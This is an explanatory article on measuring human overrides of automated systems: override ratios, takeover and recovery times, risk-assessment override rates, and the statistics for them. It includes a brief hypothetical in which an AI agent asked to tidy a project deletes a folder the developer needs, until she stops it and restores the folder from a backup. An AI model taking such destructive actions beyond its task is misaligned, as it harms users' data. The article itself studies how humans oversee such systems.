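# Measuring human override and recovery in human-machine systems

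## What counts as an override, and what counts as recovery?

A human override occurs when a person stops, replaces or reverses what an automated system has done, is doing or recommends. For example, drivers take the wheel from a steering system, doctors dismiss a computer's alert, officials set aside a risk score, and programmers halt software that is working on its own. Organisations increasingly count and time these acts. The *override ratio* is the number of overrides divided by a stated number of occasions when an override could have happened. *Time to override* is the time from a stated starting event, such as a warning or the machine's error, to the override. *Recovery time* is the time from the override to the return of a stated acceptable condition.

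Each "stated" in these definitions marks a choice that someone has to make before counting starts, and that choice varies by workplace.

A driver watches the road while her car steers itself. In a construction zone, the car starts to follow lane markings that no longer apply, so she takes over the steering. This example comes from *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report in which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out common concepts for research on automated driving. In a second example, monitoring software in an intensive-care ward raises an alert because a patient seems to be getting worse. A clinician examines the patient, finds a loose sensor and dismisses the alert. In a third, a software developer tells an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by issuing its own commands, to tidy up a project. Halfway through, she sees it deleting a folder she needs,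 so she presses stop and restores the folder from a backup.

All of these people have overridden a machine. But the driver is now driving, while the clinician has only declined a piece of advice, and the developer has stopped one course of action without yet choosing another.

### Approving beforehand, or watching and stepping in

The developer could have configured the agent to pause before every command until she approved it, and then the folder would have stayed where it was unless she clicked yes. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person in that position a gate, or "in the loop", because no output can take effect without her contribution. A person is a switch, or "on the loop", if the process delivers its outputs by default and she can prevent or change them. The classification doesn't depend on how much thought she puts in, so someone who clicks through mandatory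 sign-offs all day is still a gate.

On the scale of automation levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. The boundary between these levels is easy to miss because the scale presents it as one more step towards machine authority. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because if the human does nothing, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

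The difference matters a lot when counting overrides, because a gate produces a yes or no for every output, while a switch produces a record only when somebody intervenes. A supervisor at a switch who watched closely and rightly did nothing therefore leaves the same record as one who fell asleep. Baum and Laux argue that watchful non-intervention makes up much of effective oversight, even though it doesn't change the output. A refusal at the gate and an intervention at the switch are both overrides, since both stop something the machine recommends or is doing, but it makes little sense to add them together.

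A person can have different kinds of control over different functions of the same machine. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route around traffic unless she objects. The car also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for her to correct it as it happens. She can only adjust the braking's sensitivity beforehand, if the car permits that. A single override figure for the car would combine functions she must approve each time, functions she may override, and one she has no chance to override as it happens. BSI's *human out of the loop* (2024), an entry in a draft vocabulary from the British standards body, defines an aviation term for a system in which nobody can intervene at all. A count of zero overrides is uninformative for such a system, because no override was possible.

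Correction can also come too late to be an override. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The students had already read the answers, so the tutors' comments could only shape later ones. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous oversight. Oversight is asynchronous if the output has already taken effect, regardless of how many hours have passed. If an office holds its decisions until a reviewer has checked the day's batch, the reviewer can still override any of them.

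### Kinds of override

The simplest kind of override is a rejection, such as a clinician dismissing an alert. Rejection requires an act, so an alert that nobody read has not been overridden, although a log that records only "no action taken" does not distinguish an unread alert from a dismissed one.

A *takeover* is an override in which the human assumes continuous control, as the driver does when she steers. It often follows a *takeover request*, the machine's signal for the human to resume control, but the driver in the construction zone received none. A *disengagement* occurs when an automated driving system is switched off during a drive, either by the driver or by the system itself. A driver who presses the off button both disengages and overrides the system. If the system switches itself off, that is a disengagement but not an override, so a company's count of disengagements cannot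 be used as its count of overrides.

*Interruption* halts a process and leaves open what comes next. A developer who stops an agent may restart it a minute later with the same instructions. *Editing* keeps the machine's output and changes part of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who overrides an AI tool by changing its report. Counting edits as overrides requires a threshold. Changing "haemorrhage" to "no haemorrhage" replaces the machine's recommendation and correcting a comma does not, but many edits fall in between. Car engineers face the same problem with the steering wheel, where a hand resting on the rim is not yet an intervention. ISO's approach is to describe the thresholds for a "significant driver intervention" for each system.

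*Reversal on appeal* comes last in time. A person affected by the decision contests it, and a human examines the output and overturns it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk by the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who lists such examination after contestation as one form of human involvement, alongside approval, monitoring, correction of results and the stop button. She also notes that monitoring may cover every output or only selected samples. On appeal, by contrast, a human examines the cases that affected people contest.

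Supervisors can also intervene usefully without overriding an output. Gaube and colleagues include flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining the system in their list of interventions. Flagging and escalating leave the output standing until someone else acts on it, and retraining changes only future outputs. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish *handover*, in which humans take over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence, from *error detection*, in which humans have to identify an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. A driver may respond quickly when a chime signals a handover but be poor at noticing bad lane-keeping without an alert.

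An override also does not imply that the machine made a mistake. In another of ISO's examples, a driver in heavy traffic switches off a working traffic-jam system because she wants to leave the motorway and find a faster route.

### One timeline

A single sequence of events can hold all of these cases:

1. The machine errs, or reaches a limit it cannot handle.
2. A warning appears.
3. The human notices.
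4. The human acts.
5. The machine yields.
6. An acceptable condition returns.
7. Control goes back to the machine, if it goes back at all.

Real episodes skip steps and sometimes reorder them. There is no warning in what ISO calls a silent system failure, where the system neither detects nor signals a limitation. In cars with level 2 automation (on the scale of the engineering body SAE), the system may switch off at the moment it requests that the driver take over, before the driver has done anything. The last step can also happen without anyone deciding on it. ISO describes automated steering that resumes by itself once the driver stops moving the wheel.

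The deadline is the point at which action comes too late, and it is separate from the sequence. The *time budget* is the time from the takeover request, or the first sign of trouble, to the deadline.

| Indicator | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Time to override | a stated event, usually the error or the warning | the human's act |
| Take-over time (ISO) | the warning | the human's act |
| Decision time (ISO) | the human's detection of a silent failure | the decision to disengage |
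| System deactivation time (ISO) | the human's act | the machine's yielding |
| Time budget | the warning or first sign of trouble | the deadline |
| Recovery time | the human's act | the return of an acceptable condition |
| Driving recovery time (ISO) | the warning | the end of the driver's manoeuvre |
| Control stabilisation time (ISO) | the end of the driver's manoeuvre | driving of ordinary manual quality |

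The override ratio has no row because it measures no interval. It counts human acts and divides them by occasions.

The indicators can differ widely for the same event, as an invented example shows. A warning sounds at second 0, and the lane ends at second 10. The driver turns the wheel at second 4, completes the lane change at second 7 and is driving as steadily as usual by second 19. Her take-over time is 4 seconds. ISO's "driving recovery time" also includes the 3-second manoeuvre, so it is 7 seconds, which leaves 3 seconds of the time budget unused. Recovery time as defined above starts when she acts. It is 3 seconds if a completed lane change counts as acceptable and 15 seconds if only steady driving does. One study could therefore report a recovery of 7 seconds and another a recovery of 15 seconds for the same performance.

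The start and end of the human part are the hardest to observe. Noticing happens in the driver's head, so researchers infer it from outward signs. ISO divides take-over time into the times until the driver looks up, fixes on the road, moves a hand to the wheel, grasps it, and steers or brakes. The manoeuvre gradually gives way to the phase in which control becomes steady again, and ISO concedes that the manoeuvre's exact end can be difficult to determine. The technical report calls for clear behavioural or environmental markers.

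The timeline needs some adjustment outside driving. The car's warning concerns the machine's own limits, whereas the ward alert is the machine's output, so if a loose sensor triggers it, the error and the warning are the same event. When the clinician rightly dismisses that alert, there is nothing to restore, and a recovery time would be meaningless. The developer's case looks more like the construction zone. The agent gives no warning that it is deleting the wrong folder, it may finish its current command after she presses stop, and the acceptable condition returns only when the backup is restored.

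### Where the measures come from

Most of these indicators grew out of research on *supervisory control*, in which people give a computer intermittent instructions and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and effectors. *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) uses this definition for work as varied as target identification, robotic surgery and rock sampling. In each, the operator plans, monitors and takes back manual control when needed. The US Federal Aviation Administration had already included manual override among the minimum requirements for an automated system in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors standard.

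An older worry is whether the operator can use the ability. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed how automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator, whom the classic approach leaves responsible for abnormal conditions. Her first irony, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates it, is that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. People monitoring the system without the necessary skills would not understand what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over. Baum and Laux connect this to their distinction between gate and switch. A person who moves from gate to switch must stay vigilant without the engagement of taking part.

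Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied terms for the ways human override goes wrong. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is defined in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) as under-use. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to override an automated navigation system when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators overrode automated controllers too often, rejecting them and so undermining their benefit.

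*Trust* is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the machine will do its job. *Reliance* is the operator's behaviour in following the machine or leaving it to run. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. An override count records behaviour, so it is direct evidence of reliance, but trust can only be inferred from it.

Pina and colleagues sorted the growing number of measures into five classes: how well the mission succeeds, how efficiently the machine behaves, how efficiently the human behaves, what precedes the human's behaviour (such as workload or fatigue), and how well the team collaborates. As a rule of thumb, they recommend using at least one measure from each class. The override ratio and time to override both describe human behaviour, so an organisation that reports only those two covers one of the five classes.

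Pina and colleagues also applied the scheme to their own laboratory's past experiments. The laboratory had fairly consistently measured mission success, reaction times and the accuracy of decisions, but had neglected how operators divided their attention and how well they worked with the machine. It had also often collected several measures that largely duplicated one another. Pina and colleagues attribute this to a habit they see across the field of choosing popular measures that are easy to gather. Overrides are among the easiest things to measure because they leave time-stamped entries in a log.

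No standard appears to define "override ratio" across fields, although a brief search cannot rule one out. ISO's measures for regaining control of a car mostly concern the duration and quality of the response. Langer and colleagues include the overriding of erroneous outputs among the metrics for effective oversight, but their summary gives no formula. The closest metric is "intervention frequency", which is how often an operator interacts with the machine. It is listed in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, a review by Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018), who found no agreed set of benchmark metrics for such teams. They note that the literature also calls it "intervention rate" or "percentage requests". Intervention frequency differs from an override ratio because it includes interactions that override nothing, such as giving a robot its next instruction, and because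 a frequency per hour does not show how many chances the operator had to override.

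## How is an override ratio calculated?

An override ratio is the number of overrides divided by the number of occasions when an override could have happened. The difficult part is deciding what counts as an override and what counts as an occasion, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone how those decisions were made.

### One log, four percentages

In a hypothetical office, software makes 1,000 recommendations in a month. Staff open 200 of them, rejecting 30, editing 20 and leaving 150 unchanged. The other 800 take effect unread.

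| Counted as overrides | Divided by all 1,000 | Divided by the 200 opened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 rejections | 3% | 15% |
| 30 rejections and 20 edits | 5% | 25% |

All four percentages are correct. Dividing by 1,000 gives the share of the software's output that people changed, while dividing by 200 gives how often people changed a recommendation they had looked at.

The override ratio per output equals the share of outputs opened multiplied by the ratio per opened output, which here is 20% × 25% = 5%. If staff open only 100 recommendations next month and still change a quarter of them, the ratio per output drops to 2.5%, even though they are no more willing to accept the recommendations.

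The 20% in that identity is the share of cases that got human review, not an override ratio. A routing rule or the size of the staff usually determines that share before anyone judges a case. An office could send every case to a reviewer and still have no overrides. The reviewed cases may also differ from the rest. If staff are sent the doubtful cases, they would probably have changed far fewer than 25% of the 800 they never opened. Finding out would require reviewing a random sample of those 800.

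Some machines, such as a car that steers continuously, don't produce separate outputs to count, so analysts divide the number of overrides by exposure, such as hours or miles of operation. The result is a rate with a unit, and it can exceed 1. Suppose the office ran 40 working sessions totaling 100 hours, and its 50 overrides happened in 10 of those sessions. That makes 0.5 overrides per hour and 1.25 per session, and 25% of sessions had at least one override.

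The unit in the denominator can change a comparison. A car with 6 takeovers in 3,000 miles has 2 takeovers per 1,000 miles at any speed, but its hourly rate is 0.12 if it is driven at 60 miles per hour and 0.06 at 30. Miles per disengagement, a familiar figure for self-driving cars, is the inverse of a per-mile rate and counts disengagements rather than takeovers. Similarly, if office software doubles its hourly output and staff keep changing the same share of it, overrides per hour also double.

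### Which cases belong in the denominator?

Courts and corrections agencies use risk assessments, which turn facts such as the charge and past convictions into a score, and the score into a recommendation. Staff can usually override the recommendation. A guide from the Annie E. Casey Foundation (2006), which runs a programme to reduce juvenile detention in the United States, gives the full counts from one such tool.

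In Clark County, Nevada, a score of 15 or more indicated secure detention, 10 to 14 an alternative such as home confinement, and anything lower release. Of the 307 young people in the county's test of the tool, 115 scored below 15 and had no other ground for detention, but staff detained 73 of them. The Foundation calls this a *detain override* and gives the rate as 64%, though 73 ÷ 115 is closer to 63%. The remaining 192 either scored at least 15 or were in a special category, such as those with an outstanding warrant. Staff released 3 of them, a *release override* rate of about 2%.

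Pooling the two gives 76 overrides in 307 cases, or 25%. That figure doesn't show that staff often overrode the tool to be harsher but almost never to be more lenient.

Even the denominator of 307 is debatable, because it includes cases in which no override was possible. Of the 192 young people marked for detention, 130 were in the special or mandatory categories, and staff had no power to release some of them before a court hearing. Excluding all 130, two of whom staff released, leaves 74 overrides in 177 cases, or 42%. This excludes slightly too many cases, since staff could override some of the special categories, but it shows how much cases without a real choice can lower an override ratio.

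Someone could also divide the 73 by the 262 young people detained, which gives 28%. Voices for Children, an advocacy group in Nebraska, used this kind of ratio when it reported that 578 of the 1,191 young people detained in the state between September 2013 and August 2014 (49%) had scored for release. The Nebraska Supreme Court (2015) reported a 45% override rate for 2013 and 2014. The two percentages would confirm each other only if they shared a denominator. A detain override rate divides the 578 by everyone who scored for release, including those who went home.

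### What counts as one override?

Changed risk scores, like edited reports, raise the question of how large a change must be to count as an override, but the size of the change is easier to measure. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people on federal supervision in the United States after a conviction. A tool placed each person in one of four risk levels, and officers moved 10.6% of them to another level. A move of one level and a move of three each count as one override. Among people scored as low risk, about three-quarters of the moves officers made at their own discretion were to the next level up, while about 90% of those made under the policy on sex offences were to the highest level. An office that counts edits could likewise report rejections, edits that change the decision, and minor edits separately.

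Several overrides can come from one fault, as when a developer stops an AI agent three times because it keeps returning to the same wrong folder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a counting rule that helps here, although it was devised for failures, not overrides. The rule is to record one primary episode per failed run, tied to the earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure, and to allow a secondary episode if another fault arose independently.

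Applying the rule takes work, because people tend to intervene when they see a symptom. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was two-thirds of the run. A language model located the faults, reading each run only once. In 37 of the 88 runs that already had human labels, it placed the fault's origin earlier than the step the human had marked as decisive. It therefore makes sense to report the number of distinct faults alongside the raw count of interventions, which reflects the human's workload.

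Overrides can come from an officer's discretion or from a written policy. In the federal data, officers used their discretion to override the tool in 5.1% of cases. A policy on people convicted of sex offences led to overrides in 4.8% of cases, and policies on mental illness, violence and young people with long records in 0.7%. The Oregon Administrative Rules also allow both kinds, letting agencies base an override on changeable risk factors or on their own written policy. A policy override reflects the agency's standing disagreement with the tool's scores for a whole category of cases, so it reveals little about how officers weigh individual scores.

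Staff don't always label the two kinds correctly. In a 2016 paper on the same system, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten found 3,121 overrides logged as discretionary among 58,524 assessments. They used text-mining software to sort the officers' written reasons and found that 45% of these overrides were really policy overrides. Reclassifying them cut the discretionary rate from 5.3% to 2.9%, while the total override rate stayed at 9.4%.

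*Changes not recorded as overrides.* In Santa Clara County, California, screeners could add or subtract up to three points for circumstances such as a young person's remote involvement in the offence. An override is a departure from the final score, and screeners made these adjustments before that score was set. In a test of 293 forms, the adjustments switched the recommendation to detention in 3 cases and to release in 8, but none of these 11 changes counts as an override. The Annie E. Casey Foundation favours such adjustments partly because they tend to reduce overrides. They do, but some of the reduction occurs because staff judgement is recorded as part of the score instead of as an override.

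Those adjustments appear on the form, but other overrides go unrecorded. Some detention centres don't count a young person as detained until four or six hours have passed, so they record no override when they briefly lock up someone who scored for release. The Foundation wants centres to record such stays as detain overrides if they are overnight. An officer can also fill in an assessment and then ignore it. *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, an article by MHS, which publishes such tools, describes a 2019 study by Viglione based on 1,085 hours of observation and interviews. Probation officers in the study used the assessment to identify people's needs but didn't use that information when deciding on treatment and supervision.

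Comparing every final decision with the recommendation would count these silent workarounds, but it would also count departures by people who never consulted the tool. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) made this comparison in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* for 251,917 arraignments, the first court hearings after an arrest, from 2021 to 2023. They couldn't tell whether a judge had read the assessment, so they used the term "alignment" and didn't treat every departure as a deliberate override. They also couldn't score the recommendation to consider all options, because any decision is consistent with it.

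An override requires a recommendation. Kentucky judges already received risk predictions before June 2011, but Albright explains that these were not tied to recommendations. That month, a new policy advised judges against setting money bail in cases with lower predicted risk. Setting money bail in such a case therefore counted as an override in July but not in May.

### Published rates and limits

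A 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues reviews earlier studies, and MHS adds one from Quebec. The denominator for every rate below is everyone assessed in the group, so these rates are easier to compare than the juvenile detention figures above.

| People assessed | Share overridden | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision, 2012–2017 | 10.6% of 259,571 | nearly all to higher risk |
| Canadian adults convicted of sex crimes | 35.1% of 1,905 | mostly higher |
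| Canadian adults convicted of other crimes | 15.1% of 24,245 | mostly higher |
| Canadian youths with sexual offences | 74% of 204 | all higher |
| Canadian youths with other offences | 41.6% of 184 | all higher |
| Quebec adults, 2008–2011 | 4.1% of 15,744 | 76.5% higher |
| Canadian adults on probation or released from custody | 6.5% of 3,646 | 61% lower |

Override rates for risk scores run from 4% to 74%, so there's no normal rate. The direction is much more consistent, with staff usually raising the scores they override. The last row, from a 2018 study by Guay and Parent, is an exception. A difference in tools can't explain it, because the Quebec study in the row above used the same tool.

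Judges in New York City overrode the assessment in both directions. When it made its most favourable recommendation, release on recognizance (release without bail or supervision), judges didn't follow it in 70% of violent felony cases, 49% of nonviolent felony cases and 17% of misdemeanour cases. When it advised against such release, judges granted it anyway in 4%, 11% and 25% of those cases, respectively. For misdemeanours, the lenient override rate was higher than the harsh one. But the assessment had recommended release for 92% of people charged with misdemeanours, so harsh overrides still far outnumbered lenient ones. A report on the direction of overrides needs both rates and counts.

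Some organisations set a limit on override rates. The manual of the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a risk tool widely used in North America, advises overriding fewer than 10% of cases, according to its publisher, MHS. The Casey Foundation considers detain override rates above 15% damaging to the whole screening process. US federal policy says only that overrides should be relatively rare.

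The 10% and 15% limits can't be compared directly because their denominators differ. The Foundation's 15% limit applies only to young people whose scores qualify them for release or an alternative. In Clark County, it would have allowed 17 detain overrides among 115 such people, which is less than 6% of all 307 people screened. The county could therefore have exceeded the Foundation's limit while staying well under a limit of 10% of all cases.

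### When the mix of cases changes

An overall ratio is a weighted average of the ratios for each type of case, and the weights are the shares of each type. It can therefore move when nobody behaves differently. Suppose reviewers override 10% of routine recommendations and 50% of difficult ones, in both of two months:

| | Routine cases | Difficult cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
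| February | 4 of 40 (10%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

The overall ratio nearly doubles because more of the cases are difficult. It could rise even if the ratios for routine and difficult cases both fell. If reviewers in February had overridden 3 of the 40 routine cases (7.5%) and 27 of the 60 difficult ones (45%), the overall ratio would still have risen from 18% to 30%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

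In federal supervision, override ratios differ enough between offence types that the mix of cases affects the overall ratio. Cohen and colleagues (2016) found that officers overrode the scores of 76.6% of people convicted of sex offences and 5.0% of those convicted of drug offences. Sex offences accounted for 4% of the caseload but nearly a third of the overrides. If their share of the caseload doubled and officers overrode each type of case at the same rate as before, the overall ratio would rise from 9.4% to about 12%.

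The usual remedy is *standardisation*. An analyst picks a fixed mix of cases, applies each month's ratio for each case type to that mix, and compares the results. In the table above, January and February both come out at 18% when January's mix is the standard.

Choosing the types is harder. In New York City, Manhattan's judges followed release recommendations least or second-least often at every level of charge, so separating felonies from misdemeanours didn't improve their standing. But people charged in Manhattan had more prior convictions, pending cases and warrants. Once Goh and colleagues controlled for criminal history, demographics and other factors, Staten Island's judges followed the recommendations least, and Manhattan's were in the middle.

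Adjustment can also hide part of a disparity that matters. In violent felony cases where the assessment recommended release, judges released 43% of white people and 26% of Black people. Controls reduce this 17-point gap to 9 points. But criminal history and housing are among the factors behind the gap, and the assessment had already accounted for both when it recommended release. Goh and colleagues interpret this as judges giving these factors too much weight, which widened the racial gap. Publishing only the adjusted gap would be a mistake, because it compares similar cases and leaves out the full difference in how the two groups fared.

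### How much could chance explain?

A manager usually wants to know the underlying rate, which is the rate the same staff and software would settle at over many months. A small log gives only a rough estimate of that rate, even if it records everything that happened last month.

The simplest textbook interval behaves badly when overrides are few. For 1 override in 20 cases it runs from about −5% to 15%, and a negative override ratio is impossible. The *Wilson interval*, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. With *p* for the observed ratio, *n* for the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are:

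> [ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 1 in 20 this gives 0.9% to 23.6%. For the office's 50 changes in 200 opened recommendations it gives 19.5% to 31.4%.

The same formula gives an interval of 54% to 72% for Clark County's 73 detain overrides in 115 cases, so chance can't explain why the county was over the Foundation's 15% ceiling. Staff detained 74% of those scoring 10 to 14 and 61% of those scoring below 10, but the higher group had only 23 people, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

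If there are no overrides in *n* independent cases, the *rule of three* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the underlying override rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no overrides in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No overrides in 300 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%, and no overrides in 30 cases with a rate of up to about 10%. The bound applies to the rate at which people override the machine, which can differ from the machine's error rate.

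Both methods assume that cases are independent, but cases handled by the same person aren't. In RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, 15% of judges follow release recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% follow them more than 70% of the time. If one judge hears 300 cases without an override, that's good evidence of how rarely this judge overrides, but only weak evidence of how often the court as a whole does.

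A standard correction divides the number of cases by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per person and ρ measures how similar one person's decisions are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than decisions by different people) to 1 (identical). Suppose 10 reviewers each handled 20 of the office's 200 opened recommendations, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 4.8, so the 200 cases carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the interval around 25% widens to roughly 14% to 40%. Adding reviewers would narrow the interval much more than adding cases from the same 10 people, which would help only a little.

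Because people override at different rates, a report also needs to say what kind of average it uses. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* states that the median judge in Kentucky overrules the default of release without money bail about two-thirds of the time for defendants at low or moderate risk. The rate across all cases could differ, because some judges may handle more cases than others. If one judge overrides 10% of 800 recommendations and two others each override 60% of 100, the median judge's rate is 60%, but the court as a whole overrides 200 of 1,000 recommendations, or 20%.

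## How long do people take to override a machine?

Time to override distinguishes a driver who takes the wheel three seconds before a collision from one who takes it a quarter of a second before. An override ratio counts them the same, although only the first is likely to avoid the crash. Researchers have measured time to override mostly in driving, where people in experiments need about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from an automated car. That average depends on when timing starts and stops, and it leaves out drivers who never reacted.

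### When does the clock start?

In October 2022, a car with driver assistance switched on took a highway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down and hit the guardrail. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a timeline of the last seconds. The system stopped steering 2.4 seconds before the collision and switched off completely 1.75 seconds before it, as the car was leaving its lane. The driver braked and steered 0.75 seconds before the collision. The car gave no warning.

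The driver took 1.65 seconds to override the system, measured from when it stopped steering, or 1 second, measured from when it switched off. The time is longer if the error was entering the ramp too fast, because the measurement then starts earlier. The usual definition of takeover time doesn't apply, because it starts from a takeover request and the car never issued one.

ISO starts the driver's transition to manual control at the time stamp of the car's takeover request. If something outside the automation fails, such as a tyre, and no request follows, researchers can start from the moment the driver could perceive the failure. The request is a convenient starting point because the car logs it, but starting there excludes any time between the machine's error and its request. If a car takes four seconds to recognise that it can't handle a construction zone, and the driver then reacts in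 two, her takeover time is two seconds, even though six have passed since the error. A software update could double the car's four-second delay without changing her takeover time.

A third option is to start timing when the hazard appears, which drivers may see before the car asks for help. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) mentions an experiment in which the obstacle came into view three seconds before the request. A participant who reacted to the obstacle at once would have had a negative takeover time, measured from the request. Zhang and colleagues excluded 16 publications in which participants had several things to react to at different moments, because nobody could tell which one had prompted the takeover.

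### When does it stop?

Under ISO 21959:2020, takeover time runs from the start of the takeover request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some end takeover time at the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as a hand on the wheel or a press of the button for manual mode. Others end it at the first deliberate steering or braking. BSI's 2023 vocabulary for automated vehicles follows the second interpretation, ending takeover time at a "significant intentional intervention".

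Liang and colleagues also prefer the second reading. In two of the experiments they reviewed, the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between scenarios, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. Measuring only up to that point would miss most of the effect of a harder traffic situation.

Sensors can't detect intention, so researchers use a threshold to decide when a driver has taken over. The common threshold is a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way down, whichever comes first. These values are a convention, and some studies use others. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions*, for example, uses a steering torque above 2 newton metres or a brake pedal pressed beyond 5%. A lower threshold records the takeover earlier but is more likely to mistake a nudge of the wheel for one.

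Measured takeover time can more than double if the endpoint is regaining control of the car rather than pressing the takeover button. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, which covers 540 takeovers, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, about 7 seconds in total. The second stage also varied much more, ranging from 0.05 to 21.2 seconds, compared with 1.95 to 5.55 seconds for the button press.

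### The average in driving experiments

The figure of about 2.7 seconds comes from Zhang and colleagues, who pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They searched for experiments in which drivers with their hands and feet off the controls took over after a request or a critical event, such as an obstacle. Each study had to time drivers from that request or event until they braked, steered or pressed a button, so the pooled figure mixes different endpoints. Only five of the studies used a real car, and nearly all the others used a simulator.

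The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of participants in each experimental condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues gave every average the same weight, whether it came from 20 drivers or more than 100, so the overall mean is not an average across individual drivers. Their standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the group averages varied, not how much drivers within a group varied.

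The longest average came from an experiment where participants could take over at any point during a 60-second countdown. The shortest, 0.87 seconds, came from one where participants braked for a salient red stop sign. We can infer little from this gap about how fast people can take over, because drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a driver's ability to act quickly and her motivation to do so, a distinction they borrow from research on ordinary braking.

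To find out what else changes takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions that differed in only one factor within the same experiment. They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant. The model's baseline is an urgent takeover from a level 3 car, in which the driver may look away from the road until the car issues a takeover request. The baseline driver is doing a visual task without holding a device, the request is audible, and there is no other traffic. The model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds under these conditions.

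| Change | Average difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A generous time budget instead of a tight one | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing a visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| An audible request instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| A second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not included |

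The effects in the two columns have the same direction but not always the same size. Some of the comparisons within experiments, including those for traffic and audible requests, are based on five or fewer studies. The model uses all the data but can't control for things that few papers report, such as how tired the drivers were. The first row of the model column compares low urgency with high urgency, which isn't quite the same as comparing two time budgets.

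Within experiments, a takeover request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. A simple comparison across experiments gives the opposite, misleading result: groups that received a request took 2.75 seconds on average, and groups that received none took 2.40. This is probably because the studies without requests mostly involved level 2 cars, whose drivers have to keep watching the road and were therefore readier to act.

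Researchers disagree about whether age affects take-over time. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect, even though the experiments compared age groups as far apart as 20 and 70. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) concludes from 143 papers that older drivers are generally slower. Older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may compensate with caution, taking over promptly even when they don't strictly have to.

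The 2.72-second figure could be too low or too high for real roads. It may be too low because participants get practice in the laboratory. They were about a second faster at their second takeover, and most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. A driver who hasn't had to take over in months is more like a participant on the first attempt. The averages also left out people who never responded. But nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so participants may have felt less need to hurry, which would make the figure too high.

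Takeover times recorded in real cars are shorter. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues (2019) of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. A simple average of the four means would be at least 1.40 seconds, so the overall average must give more weight to manufacturers with more takeovers, and most of the takeovers must have come from manufacturers whose drivers responded quickly. If the drivers were employees testing the cars, they were paid to watch the road, and their times would be a poor guide to how fast a customer reading a book would respond.

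### Little warning, or none

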